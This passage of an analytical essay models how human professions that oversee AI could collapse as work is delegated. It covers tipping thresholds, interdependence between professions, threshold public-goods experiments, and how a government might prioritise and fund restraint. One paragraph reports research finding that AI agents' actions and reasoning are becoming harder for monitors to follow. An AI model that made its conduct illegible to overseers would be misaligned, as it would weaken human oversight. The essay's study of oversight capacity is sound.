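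Closures can also be informative if researchers track enrolment at the nearest surviving schools. In the ten-school example, the survivors were safe if they took over the recruits of the schools that closed. But a closure could also weaken the survivors by breaking up a shared examining board or convincing school-leavers that the profession has no future. Several closures in a row don't prove that one caused another, since falling demand can close ten schools in the same year without any of them affecting the others. If enrolment at the nearest survivors rises after a closure, the system is absorbing the loss, but if it falls by more than it does in similar regions without a closure, one closure may be leading to the next.

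### Early-warning statistics and their false alarms

Ecologists have looked for warning signs that appear before a system tips, and Park and colleagues suggest looking for the same signs in human skill. The main one is *critical slowing down*. Near a tipping point, the forces that restore a system after a small disturbance get weaker, so it takes longer to recover. The effects of successive disturbances then add up, and the variance of the measurements rises.

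We can use Battu's equation to calculate how large the signal would be. The table gives the time a profession would need to recover halfway from a small setback, such as the loss of a few good teachers. These times are a new calculation, which uses the same rates as before and assumes that unpractised skill halves in six months.

| Practice | Halfway recovery, exponent 2 | Halfway recovery, exponent 1 |
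|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 0.6 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 0.55 | 9 months | 3 months |
| 0.51 | 25 months | 4 months |
| 0.3 | collapsed | 12 months |
| 0.25 | collapsed | 24 months |

With an exponent of 2, recovery slows sharply before the collapse at 0.5. But it slows just as much with an exponent of 1, where there is no sudden collapse. A regulator who saw recovery times rise from 2 months to 24 would know that the profession was in trouble, but not whether a sudden collapse lay ahead.

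The warning may also come too late. If practice falls by two percentage points a year, the profession with an exponent of 2, starting at 0.55, collapses in two and a half years. Recovering even halfway from one setback during that time takes at least nine months, so only two or three such recoveries could be observed.

Rising variance is even easier to misread. If a ministry compares the variance of ten yearly pass rates with that of the ten before them, and nothing has changed, chance alone will make the later variance at least 3.2 times the earlier one about one time in 20. A ministry that watched 60 specialisms could expect three false alarms.

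A shrinking profession also produces false alarms. When 200 candidates sit an exam and each has an 80% chance of passing, the pass rate typically varies by about 3 percentage points from year to year. With 50 candidates, it varies by about 6. The variance quadruples even though the candidates are equally able. Anyone who uses variance as a warning sign has to correct for the number of candidates first.

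Some thresholds give no such warning. In the one-school profession, nothing slows down or fluctuates more as recruitment approaches 400 a year, because the minimum comes from the school's budget, not from how skill recovers.

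## Moving from single professions to society-wide oversight

A country relies on many professions to oversee AI, and they won't all collapse at the same human-run share. A hypothetical country might have 100 professions of equal size, with collapse thresholds spaced evenly between 10% and 60%. If the human-run share falls at the same pace in all of them, two professions collapse with each percentage point. At a share of 50% the country has 80 left, at 35% it has 50, and at 10% it has none. The total therefore declines in a straight line even though each profession collapses abruptly.

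The line is straight only because the thresholds differ so much. If they all lay between 33% and 37%, the country would lose every profession within four percentage points. Wide differences seem more likely, since even a single rule can produce them. Under Ohio's minimum of five degrees a year, a programme that awards 50 a year can lose 90% of its students, while one that awards six can lose only about 17%.

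Differences between people soften a collapse in the same way. Park and colleagues' equations, which treat everyone as identical, predict a loss of skill 46% to 152% larger than their simulations of varied individuals do. In the simulations, people who use little AI keep their skills and raise the average.

### Tasks that need several professions

Checking an AI-designed drug might take a chemist, a toxicologist, a doctor, a statistician and a lawyer. If any one of these professions is lost, the other four can't complete the check. Suppose every oversight task needs five professions and their thresholds are independent. When half of all professions survive, the chance that a given task still has all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

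| Human-run share | Professions left out of 100 | Tasks that still have all five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 100% |
| 55% | 90 | 59% |
| 50% | 80 | 33% |
| 45% | 70 | 17% |
| 35% | 50 | 3% |

Over the first ten percentage points, the country loses a fifth of its professions and two thirds of its oversight tasks. The fall is steep but continuous, and it reverses if the professions recover.

The fall is gentler if professions can stand in for one another. If a task needs only any four of its five professions, 74% of tasks survive at a share of 50%, and 19% at 35%. The fall is also gentler if a task's five professions have the same threshold, perhaps because they train in the same faculty. They then survive or fail together, and half of all tasks survive at 35%.

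*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models work that succeeds only if every stage is right. If AI gets each stage right 60% of the time, the whole job succeeds 21.6% of the time with three stages and 7.8% with five. The organisation can do only one human review at a time, and each review may correct an error, train the reviewer and improve the AI. The best policy usually sends the reviewer to the stage where the AI is least accurate. It produces 11% more than spreading reviews evenly with three stages, and 30% more with five.

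Heydari's model has no forgetting, so a government can't use it to decide which skills to preserve. But the multiplication also matters when a government can rescue only five professions. At a share of 35%, rescuing all five professions behind one task raises that task's chance of survival from 3% to 100%, while rescuing one profession behind each of five tasks raises each task's chance only to 6%.

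### Professions that depend on one another

Professions can also depend on one another to survive. Toxicologists, for example, learn part of their trade from pathologists and statisticians. The next table shows a new calculation in which each profession relies on three others, chosen at random. A profession collapses if the human-run share falls below its own threshold or if too few of those three survive. The figures are for a very large number of professions, scaled to 100.

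| Human-run share | Left if they need no others | Left if each needs one of its three | Left if each needs two of its three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 55% | 90 | 90 | 83 |
| 50% | 80 | 79 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| 30% | 40 | 18 | 0 |
| 25% | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If each profession needs only one of its three partners, the total declines gradually and reaches zero at a share of about 27%. If each needs two, 75 professions still function at about 54%, and then all of them fail, because each collapse deprives others of a partner. In that case society as a whole has a collapse threshold, even though the professions' own thresholds are far apart. It also has hysteresis. Returning the share to 60% wouldn't revive the professions, since none can restart until two of its partners have. Where one partner is enough, a few revived professions could help the rest recover.

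Physicists have found a similar contrast in networks. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models pairs of networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. A single random network holds together if its members average more than one link each, but two networks that depend on each other completely require an average of about 2.4.

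Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, then varied the share of each network's members that depend on the other network. The collapse is gradual when few members do, but becomes abrupt as more do. If two networks are equally dense and every member of the second depends on the first, the collapse becomes abrupt when about 21% of the first also depends on the second. One-way dependence therefore isn't enough for an abrupt collapse in this case.

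Geography can make interdependent networks more fragile. In *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012), members link only to their neighbours on a grid, and any dependence between two grids makes the collapse abrupt. A grid on its own holds together until about 41% of its members have failed, but two fully dependent grids collapse at about 17%. *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations* (2010) finds that backup partners make the collapse gradual only when each member has a very large number of them.

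That result is more severe than the table's because members of these networks also fail if they lose contact with the main body of their own network. A power station may work that way, but an isolated school of toxicology can keep teaching. The physics is a good reason to look for mutual dependence between professions, but a government can't use it to work out at what share they would collapse.

One profession can also weaken another without destroying it. *Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2014) studies systems that each have a tipping point, where a change in one system moves the tipping point of the next. In the paper's simplest equations, a system on its own tips when the pressure on it reaches about 0.38. A system with a weak link to a neighbour can withstand 0.44 while the neighbour is close to tipping, but only 0.27 once the neighbour has tipped. A profession under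 a pressure of 0.3 would look safe until its neighbour collapsed, and would then collapse too.

Collapse can also skip a profession. In a chain of three, the second may weaken but survive, and still pass on enough strain to collapse the third if the third is already close to its limit. Brummitt and colleagues applied the idea to the Arab Spring and found that protests tended to spread locally but also seemed to skip some countries. After one profession collapses, a ministry should therefore check the professions closest to their own limits, even those with no direct tie to it.

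### When a critical human-run share exists

Within a single profession, a critical share exists only if the institutions that hold back depend on one another. In the earlier example of a profession with 1,000 entrants a year, 100 hospitals might each recruit ten. The table gives the long-run number of practitioners in two cases. In the first, each hospital trains its own recruits and needs five a year to do so. In the second, all the hospitals share one school that needs 400.

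| Who holds back | Each hospital trains its own | All share one school |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hospitals keep all their work | 9,000 | 0 |
| All 100 keep 30% of their work | 0 | 0 |
| 45 hospitals keep all their work | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| All 100 keep 45% of their work | 0 | 13,500 |

With a shared school, only the total matters, and the critical share is 40%. With separate training, a single hospital can carry on with 300 practitioners regardless of what the other 99 do. Whether 300 are enough depends on how much work they have to check, not on the share of hospitals that held back from delegating. But separate training fails if every hospital delegates most of its work, because none would have enough recruits to teach.

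Hospitals that train their own staff may still share journals, suppliers and licensing exams. A journal or a maker of surgical instruments needs a minimum number of customers, some of whom can be abroad. The critical share is therefore lower in a large country, or in one whose neighbours still do the work themselves.

Majority rule, by contrast, creates a threshold in the share of professionals who use AI. If members of a profession vote on its licensing exam, those who use AI can abolish the part taken without it once they are more than half, however large the country is. Where courts judge a doctor's care by what most colleagues do, working without AI could become negligent at about the same point. A legislature could remove both thresholds by letting the minority keep its own exam and standard of care.

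Partial separation may be safer than complete separation. *Spatial heterogeneity enhance robustness of large multi-species ecosystems* models an ecosystem as many communities with some migration between them. Because the communities don't all grow and shrink at the same time, the ecosystem survives beyond the point at which a uniform one would fail. It is most robust when migration is moderate. Training schools might similarly benefit from lending one another teachers while keeping their own methods and budgets, though a model of species is only weak evidence about schools.

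### What ecologists found when they looked for thresholds

There is far more data on thresholds in ecosystems than in professions. In 2020 a team of ecologists combined 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 results. Each meta-analysis pooled experiments on one kind of pressure, such as warming or fertiliser. In 23 of the 36, the ecosystems' response changed as the pressure grew.

Signs of a threshold were much rarer. If some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others haven't, their responses should suddenly become more varied. The variation changed significantly in only eight of the meta-analyses, and the pattern fit a threshold in only three. None of the meta-analyses showed responses falling into two separate groups. The team concluded that environmental managers shouldn't expect to find thresholds they can use. It also warned that looking for thresholds leads people to underestimate small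 pressures, some of which had large effects.

The team's own simulations weaken the negative result, because moderate noise was enough to hide thresholds that the researchers had built in. Other ecologists replied that there is extensive evidence of sudden shifts in particular ecosystems, and that pooling cases with different thresholds can hide all of them. The 100 professions are an extreme example, because the national total follows a straight line even though every profession has a jump.

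The reply also argued that knowing a threshold exists can be useful even if nobody can locate it. In an experiment with Colombian fishers, that knowledge was enough for them to avoid the threshold. And a regulator can limit damage to what people consider acceptable without claiming that anything sudden happens beyond the limit.

Smooth national statistics on oversight therefore can't rule out collapses in single professions, so a ministry would need figures for each one. Pressures too small to push a profession past its threshold also matter. A profession that shrinks to half its former size has lost half its overseers, even if its threshold is at 20%.

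### Moving people to other skills

People whose work is taken over by AI may take up something else, so the country might gain one skill as it loses another. Park and colleagues test this with two skills that compete for the same time. When AI takes over the first skill and nobody uses the time saved, the first skill collapses and the second doesn't change. When people put all the time saved into the second skill, the average of the two ends modestly above its starting level. When AI is good at both skills, both collapse, however people divide their time.

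Moving people therefore helps only while AI is strong in one field and weak in the other. By the paper's benchmarks, that period can be short. A doctor who took up programming in March 2023 would have left a field where GPT-4 matched experts for one where it reached 67% of their level. By May 2024, GPT-4o had reached 90% of expert level in programming and exceeded the paper's 85% threshold in all four fields the paper compares. Park and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may overstate how well AI does real work, so the actual period may have been longer.

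The average of two skills is also a poor measure of oversight. If one skill falls to zero and the other rises to its maximum of one, the average is one half, but nobody can competently oversee a task that needs both. For example, a radiologist who retrains as a family doctor may do more good than before, but there may be nobody left to check the scans.

Moving from one skill to another could preserve oversight if the second skill were checking the AI's work in the first. Heydari notes that people who delegate may get worse at doing a task while getting better at supervising it. How long this lasts is uncertain. Supervisors may still need regular work of their own, as the American submarine yards said of their designers.

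### Whether experts can oversee an AI that outperforms them

A country could keep all its experts and still lose oversight if AI became so much better than they are that their corrections did harm. Heydari cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did much better than people alone. On average, though, these combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

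An expert who is less accurate than an AI can make its results worse by overruling it, but can still help find its errors. Suppose an AI and an expert answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with the AI wrong 2% of the time and the expert 10%, independently of each other. They disagree on 116 questions, and the AI is wrong on only 18 of those. If the expert overrules the AI every time, the error rate rises from 2% to 10%. But if a decisive test such as a biopsy can settle each disagreement, the expert's objections help correct 18 of the AI's 20 errors.

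As the AI improves, the same expert finds fewer errors. If the AI is wrong only once in 1,000 questions, the expert disagrees with it about 100 times for each error it makes, and testing every disagreement may take more effort than it is worth. The expert is as skilled as before but no longer provides much oversight, unless tests are easy to run or errors are disastrous.

It also matters which errors the expert can recognise. In Heydari's example, two training histories both leave people with an unaided accuracy of 68%, but with different abilities to catch the AI's mistakes. An exam that measures only accuracy would rate the two groups as equal. Trainees who learn to reason as the AI does may score well on such an exam and still miss the cases the AI misses.

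Experts may also check less as AI becomes more reliable, even if they remain fully able to check, because there are fewer errors to find and each check is worth less. Heydari distinguishes this from a loss of skill because the remedies differ. Rewards or clearer responsibility may restore effort, while lost skill needs practice. An employer can tell which problem it has by planting errors in the AI's output and comparing how many errors experts catch in ordinary work with how many they catch when they have a strong reason to try.

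Measuring how much better people do with AI than without it can mislead. In another of Heydari's examples, performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of AI grows from 10 points to 15, even though people do worse both with and without it.

In some fields, machines can do much of the checking. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that the conclusion holds. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, if a program for sorting names is only required to produce a list in alphabetical order, a program that deletes every name meets the requirement. Someone has to notice that the program should also be required to keep all the names.

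Reading a short statement takes less expertise than checking a long proof, so proof checkers could reduce the number of professions a task needs. At a human-run share of 50%, reducing that number from five to three raises the task's chance of survival from 33% to 51%. But this works only where people can state exactly what a correct result is, which they can do for a theorem and some software but rarely for a diagnosis or a court judgment.

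AI agents may be getting harder to monitor. Developers commonly use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Human experts rely on much of the same evidence to investigate incidents. If an agent's records no longer showed why it acted, a country would need more expertise to provide the same oversight, and some failures might be impossible for any expert to explain.

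## Deciding how much restraint is enough

An institution that keeps its human experts bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals. How many institutions will still limit delegation depends on whether the profession has a collapse threshold and how precisely they know where it is.

### Two games among 100 institutions

Each of 100 institutions decides whether to keep its human experts. Keeping them lowers an institution's own payoff by 1. In the first game, which has no threshold, every institution that keeps its experts also adds 0.05 to the payoff of each of the 100, including itself. If all of them keep their experts, each gains 5 and gives up 1. But any one of them could drop its experts, save 1 and lose only 0.05, so in the end none keeps them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, even though all would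 be better off if everyone contributed.

In the second game, each institution gains 10 if at least 30 hold back, and nothing otherwise. Having none hold back is still a stable outcome, because an institution that held back alone would lose 1 and gain nothing. Having exactly 30 hold back is also stable. If one of the 30 stopped, it would gain 1 but lose 10, and if a 31st joined them, it would lose 1 and gain nothing.

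The 30 institutions that hold back each have a net gain of 9, while the other 70 each gain 10, so every institution would rather be one of the 70. They also need to know what the others are doing. If they all decide independently and hold back with the same probability, the chance that exactly 29 of the other 99 hold back, so that one more makes the difference, is at most 8.8%. Holding back is then worth at most 0.88 to an institution, which is less than the 1 it gives up by doing so. A public register of who has committed could solve this problem cheaply.

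If the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 20 to 60, it has 41 possible values. Within this range, one more restrainer raises the chance of success by 1/41 and expects to gain 10/41, or about 0.24. That is less than the 1 it gives up by restraining itself, so institutions abandon restraint. If the range is only 28 to 32, one more restrainer expects to gain 2, and restraint by 32 institutions is stable. In this game, restraint is stable as long as the range contains fewer than ten values.

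Restraint is worthwhile for the group even with the wide range. If one more institution holds back, the combined expected gain for all 100 is 24, so a government that could decide for them would have 60 hold back.

### What people do when they play for money

Most experiments on such games are about climate change. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski and co-workers put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below €120, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group.

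Paying an equal share leaves a player with €20. A player who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Five of ten groups reached the target at 90% risk, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. Institutions that consider the loss of a profession unlikely, or harmless to themselves, may behave like the groups that faced a 10% risk.

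In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) made the threshold itself uncertain. Their 400 students played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05, and everyone in the group lost €15 if its total fell short of the threshold. Before contributing, players announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding pledge of their own.

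When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the average group contribution fell from 151 chips to 77. Only one group in ten contributed more than 100, which gave it a 7% chance of reaching the threshold, and it failed. Contributing all 200 chips would have left each player with €30, compared with €16 if nobody contributed.

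This suggests that locating the threshold would increase cooperation within a profession more than better estimating the severity of the collapse would.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculates how much uncertainty the group could tolerate. An expensive chip costs its owner €0.95 after the €0.05 return, and it raises the chance of avoiding a €15 loss by one divided by the width of the range, so contributing it is worthwhile only if the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 500 students.

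| Possible thresholds | Groups of ten that avoided the loss for certain |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8 out of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 out of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 out of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 out of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 out of 10 |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss, while no group facing a range of 140 to 160 escaped it. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to end cooperation, as the calculation predicted.

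Even an uncertain threshold makes people contribute more than they would without one. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups contributed 49 chips on average when there was no threshold, 77 when it was uncertain and 151 when it was known. In *Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems* (Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter), a study of 624 participants, thresholds also raised contributions, and the prospect of a loss raised them further. A warning about a possible collapse may therefore prompt useful extra effort if the decline turns out to be smooth, but that effort could still be too little to prevent a collapse if there is a threshold.

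The three papers by Barrett and Dannenberg report identical results for the known threshold and for the range of 100 to 200, down to the share of players who kept their pledges. The papers apparently share those groups, so they aren't three independent tests, and other researchers' findings therefore matter.

### Where later experiments agree and disagree

In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty generally made success less likely. The effect was worst when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. Most ministries are in that position too. Groups did better if their members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

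*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played a game over ten rounds, so they could see whether others kept their word. The average chance of avoiding the loss was 90% when the threshold was known to be $120, and 42% when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Contributions fell much less, from $119 to $101. Uncertainty may therefore weaken cooperation in a repeated game without destroying it.

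Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 had no effect, but narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance of success to 61%, though the experiment was too small to rule out luck. Full safety in the second case required $22 from each player instead of $20, and only two groups in ten paid it.

Knowing the threshold may not be enough if reaching it is expensive. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell report a later experiment with 750 people. When the threshold was known, all the groups reached it if it required half of the players' money, but only 64% did if it required three quarters.

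Other groups in this experiment learned halfway through that the threshold was probably near 150 tokens instead of 100. They contributed more, but only 28% to 36% of them reached 150. A group on course for 100 tokens had contributed about 50 at that point, so to reach 150, all five players would have had to contribute the maximum in every remaining round. A profession that finds out late that it needs more trainees may have the same problem, because it can't make up for the years when it trained too few.

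The second result comes from Vienna, where an experiment with 580 students and a design close to Barrett and Dannenberg's failed to replicate their finding. Groups had an average chance of success of 60% when the threshold was known and 50% when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The expensive chips cost half as much as in the original experiment, which may have helped groups succeed. The Vienna students also mostly kept their pledges, whereas 82% of the original players facing the wide range contributed less than they had promised. The original players had practised five times with changing partners, and may have learned not to trust one another.

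Uncertainty did much more harm in Vienna when every player had to reach the threshold individually. The chance of success then fell from 90% to 15%, because nobody could make up for a player who contributed too little. Oversight tasks that need several professions work the same way, because extra toxicologists can't replace missing statisticians.

The participants were students and online volunteers who played for small sums, whereas institutions differ in size, can watch one another's hiring for years, and answer to regulators. The experiments are most useful as evidence of the direction of the effect, and the figure of 15.8 chips can't be used to estimate how precisely anyone must know the minimum size of a medical school. But the same comparison applies to a real profession, where one has to ask how much a single institution's restraint changes the chance of keeping the profession, and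 whether that institution gains enough from the change to justify the restraint.

### Making restraint worth its cost

Large owners have a stronger reason to hold back. A company that owns five of the 100 institutions expects to gain 5 × 0.24, or about 1.2, from each one that holds back, which exceeds the cost of 1 even when the threshold could be anywhere from 20 to 60. Twenty such companies could keep 60 institutions human-run without outside pressure, provided each trusted the others to do the same. A national health service has an even stronger reason, because it bears nearly all of the loss.

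Small institutions could sign an agreement that takes effect only when 60 have joined. If exactly 60 are willing, any one of them could stop the agreement by refusing, but refusing would save it 1 and lose it 10. The weakness is that if one later left, the other 59 would still have good reason to continue, and the one leaving would know this.

Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Insurers and public buyers could similarly refuse to deal with institutions that keep no experts. With a threshold between 20 and 60, a penalty of 0.8 is enough to keep an institution from leaving a group of 60, because 0.8 plus the expected gain of 0.24 exceeds the cost of 1. The penalty has to be larger than 1 to get the first institutions to join, because one more member makes no difference to the outcome at that stage.

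A committed minority may also persuade others to join. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which a small fraction of unconditional cooperators can stabilise cooperation, though the benefit depends on how strongly the rest copy whoever is doing best. In the game with a known threshold of 30, if the law commits 20 public hospitals to restraint, only ten other institutions have to trust one another. When the threshold is known only to lie within the wide range, the same commitment gives no other institution enough reason to join, because one more restrainer still gains only 0.24.

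Whether voluntary restraint can work therefore depends partly on the kind of threshold. A school's minimum intake is in its accounts or in a statute, so institutions can know it to within a few trainees. Nobody can locate a tipping point in expertise that precisely. If a profession faces a tipping point, a government probably can't rely on agreements among small institutions and will have to require restraint or pay for it.

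### How people who check AI work get drawn into delegating

Competition can make institutions give up checking even where there is no threshold. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma among many users. Each does best by accepting AI output unchecked while others verify theirs. If everyone does this, errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the output. The value of delegating to one user is

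U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n

where n is the share of users who delegate, P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, and r is the gain from working the same way as everyone else. Quality starts to fall once n passes a critical level. Hila doesn't estimate that level or any other part of the formula.

An invented example can show how the trap works. Verified work has a quality of 1 and takes 1 unit of effort. Delegated work takes half a unit, and its quality falls steadily from 0.9 when nobody else delegates to 0.4 when everyone does. Users in both groups gain 0.5 times the share of users who work the same way. If all verify, each gets 1.5, and if all delegate, each gets 1.3. But however many users delegate, delegating is better than verifying by 0.3. Users who want to check their work lose out until they stop, which Hila calls "delegation lock-in".

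Without the gain from working like everyone else, delegating beats verifying only until 80% of users delegate, so a fifth of them go on verifying. Hila also considers a lasting minority of verifiers plausible, but because some people value accuracy or understanding and local norms support them. A fifth would be enough to sustain a profession with ten schools whose recruits can move between them, but not the one-school profession, which needs at least 40%.

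To get more people to verify, Hila favours institutional rules on disclosure, audits and penalties. In the example, any penalty above 0.3 for unchecked work makes verifying the better choice at every level of n.

The argument depends on the quality of delegated work falling as more people delegate, which is far from certain while AI is improving quickly. If that quality stayed at 0.9, everyone would get 2.3 by delegating, and in ordinary times there would be no trap. People would lose out only when they had to take over the work or catch an error that no machine had caught.

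### Four cases

The table compares restraint by many institutions with restraint by few, using the profession from the first section, which has 30,000 people and 1,000 entrants a year. The first two rows show how many people the profession has in the long run if the human-run share stays constant. The last two show the time until recruitment ends if competition lowers the share by one percentage point a year.

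| | Half of institutions hold back | A fifth hold back |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold, constant share | 15,000 people | 6,000 people |
| Threshold at 40%, constant share | 15,000 people | 0 people |
| No threshold, falling share | 50 years | 20 years |
| Threshold at 40%, falling share | 10 years | 0 years |

If there is no collapse threshold, every institution that holds back preserves some capacity for oversight. If there is one, a fifth of institutions holding back alone can only delay the collapse, though skilled staff from other institutions could fill their 6,000 posts for 24 to 48 years after the school closed, depending on how retirements were spread over time.

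If there is no threshold, a small institution has little reason of its own to hold back. A known threshold gives institutions close to it a strong reason to hold back, but gives those far below it none.

A ministry usually won't know which row applies. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the profession has a threshold at 40%, restraint by 30% of institutions preserves 7,200 people on average, and restraint by 41% preserves 12,300. The extra 11 percentage points preserve 5,100 more people on average, compared with 3,300 if the ministry were sure there was no threshold. So even a fairly unlikely threshold is a good reason to raise restraint above the level where the threshold might be.

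If that level is out of reach, lowering the threshold may be easier than raising the share. If, for example, the school costs €20 million a year to run and receives €50,000 per entrant, it breaks even at 400 entrants. A subsidy of €10 million a year would keep it open with 200. The restraining fifth could then sustain 6,000 practitioners permanently, at a public cost of about €1,700 a year per practitioner.

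### What delay is worth

Competition may eventually end restraint, but a slower decline in the share of work run by humans leaves more time to make training independent of that share. A government could do this with mandatory practice or a paid core workforce, or perhaps try to keep people learning by limiting the precision of AI advice.

Imagine a profession whose human-run share is 60% and falls by two points a year towards a threshold at 40%. It would reach the threshold in ten years, or in 20 if partial restraint halved the pace. The extra decade makes a difference only if rebuilding the profession's training takes between 10 and 20 years, because a faster rebuild would finish without the delay and a slower one would still finish too late. Rebuilding might take that long in a field like submarine design, where training a leader takes 10 to 15 years.

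If rebuilding is equally likely to take any time from 5 to 25 years, restraint raises the chance of finishing in time from 25% to 75%. We can price this benefit by assuming that losing the profession would cost society €1 billion a year forever, with a discount rate of 3% a year.

| What the government does | Most it should pay for 20 years of restraint |
|---|---|
| Starts rebuilding at once | €930 million a year |
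| Never rebuilds | €430 million a year |
| Would start at once without restraint, but starts ten years late with it | €320 million a year |

These figures leave out the cost of rebuilding. Restraint is worth something even if nobody rebuilds, because a loss in 20 years counts for less today than a loss in 10 years. But it is worth more than twice as much if somebody uses the extra time to rebuild. In the last row, the government puts off rebuilding because the decline is slower, so the chance of finishing in time is still only 25%.

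In a profession with no threshold, the same delay has a smaller but more certain benefit. Over 20 years, 10,000 people would enter instead of 8,000. They could also teach if the country later decided to restore the profession.

### Which professions to protect first

The difference protection would make is a better guide to which profession to protect first than the danger each one faces, because some professions will probably disappear whatever a government does and others would be easy to bring back. In a hypothetical comparison of three professions, going without each one would cost €200 million a year until someone rebuilt it, and protecting each one would cost €200 million in total.

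| Profession | Chance of loss without protection | Chance of loss with protection | Years to rebuild | Loss avoided per €1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 20 | €6.00 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 2 | €1.60 |
| C | 95% | 85% | 20 | €2.00 |

Profession A should get priority, even though it is in the least danger. Profession B is like celestial navigation, which a navy could drop and later restore from textbooks. Profession C may need a different kind of help, such as a lower minimum for its school.

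An estimate of the harm from losing a profession's expertise should include the damage to other professions that depend on it and the harm from AI errors that nobody could catch until the expertise is rebuilt. How long rebuilding takes depends heavily on whether other countries or neighbouring fields will still have teachers to lend. A government can ask about that now, before other countries delegate the same work.

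These probabilities will be rough guesses. A ministry can check whether the professions' ranking changes when it halves or doubles them. Here, profession A stays ahead of C even if protection lowers A's risk by 15 percentage points instead of 30.

### How large a safety margin to keep

A ministry that believes a threshold is at 40% should keep raising the human-run share past 41%, until the drawbacks of one more point outweigh the reduction in risk. The table shows where that happens if the true threshold follows a bell curve centered on the ministry's estimate. A standard deviation of 5 points means the true threshold has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 35% and 45%.

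| Value of the profession, relative to the cost of one more point | Margin if the standard deviation is 5 | Margin if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 points | 17 points |
| 400 times | 13 points | 24 points |

Doubling the uncertainty adds more to the margin than quadrupling the value of the profession. A study that halved the uncertainty for the more valuable profession would let the ministry delegate about ten points more of its work with less risk than before.

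The share may also keep falling while the ministry works out that something is wrong. If it drops by two points a year and a response takes five years, the ministry needs to add ten points to its margin. For the less valuable profession with a standard deviation of 5, it should therefore act when the share reaches about 60%, though its best guess for the threshold is 40%.

Institutions are unlikely to adopt such a margin on their own. In the experiment where full safety cost $22 each, most groups aimed for the middle of the range, which left them with an even chance of losing almost everything. Someone with authority over the whole profession has to set the margin and check that institutions keep to it. An interim target may help. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which a mid-game target modestly improved groups' chances of reaching the final target.

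### When to concentrate effort

Suppose a ministry can fund 300 extra training posts a year across three professions. Each profession has one school, which has 250 entrants and needs 400 to stay open. Dividing the posts equally would leave each school with 350 entrants, so all three would close, whereas giving 150 posts to each of two schools would keep those two open and their professions alive.

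Concentration still helps if the ministry knows only that each minimum is somewhere between 300 and 500. With 350 entrants apiece, each school has a 25% chance of staying open, so on average 0.75 of the three survive. With 400 entrants at two of them, the average is one. Putting 250 of the posts into a single school saves that one for certain. A country that must keep at least one of the three would choose that, while one that hopes to keep two would have to risk losing them all.

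Before abandoning a profession, the ministry should find out whether its school could merge with another or send its trainees abroad. It should also ask whether the professions it keeps are useful without the ones it abandons.

Without a threshold, 300 posts add 300 trained people wherever the ministry places them, so it can put the posts where overseers are scarcest. Spreading the posts across fields is even better for maintaining the kind of general knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because the first few contributors in a neglected field add far more than the last few in a well-staffed one.
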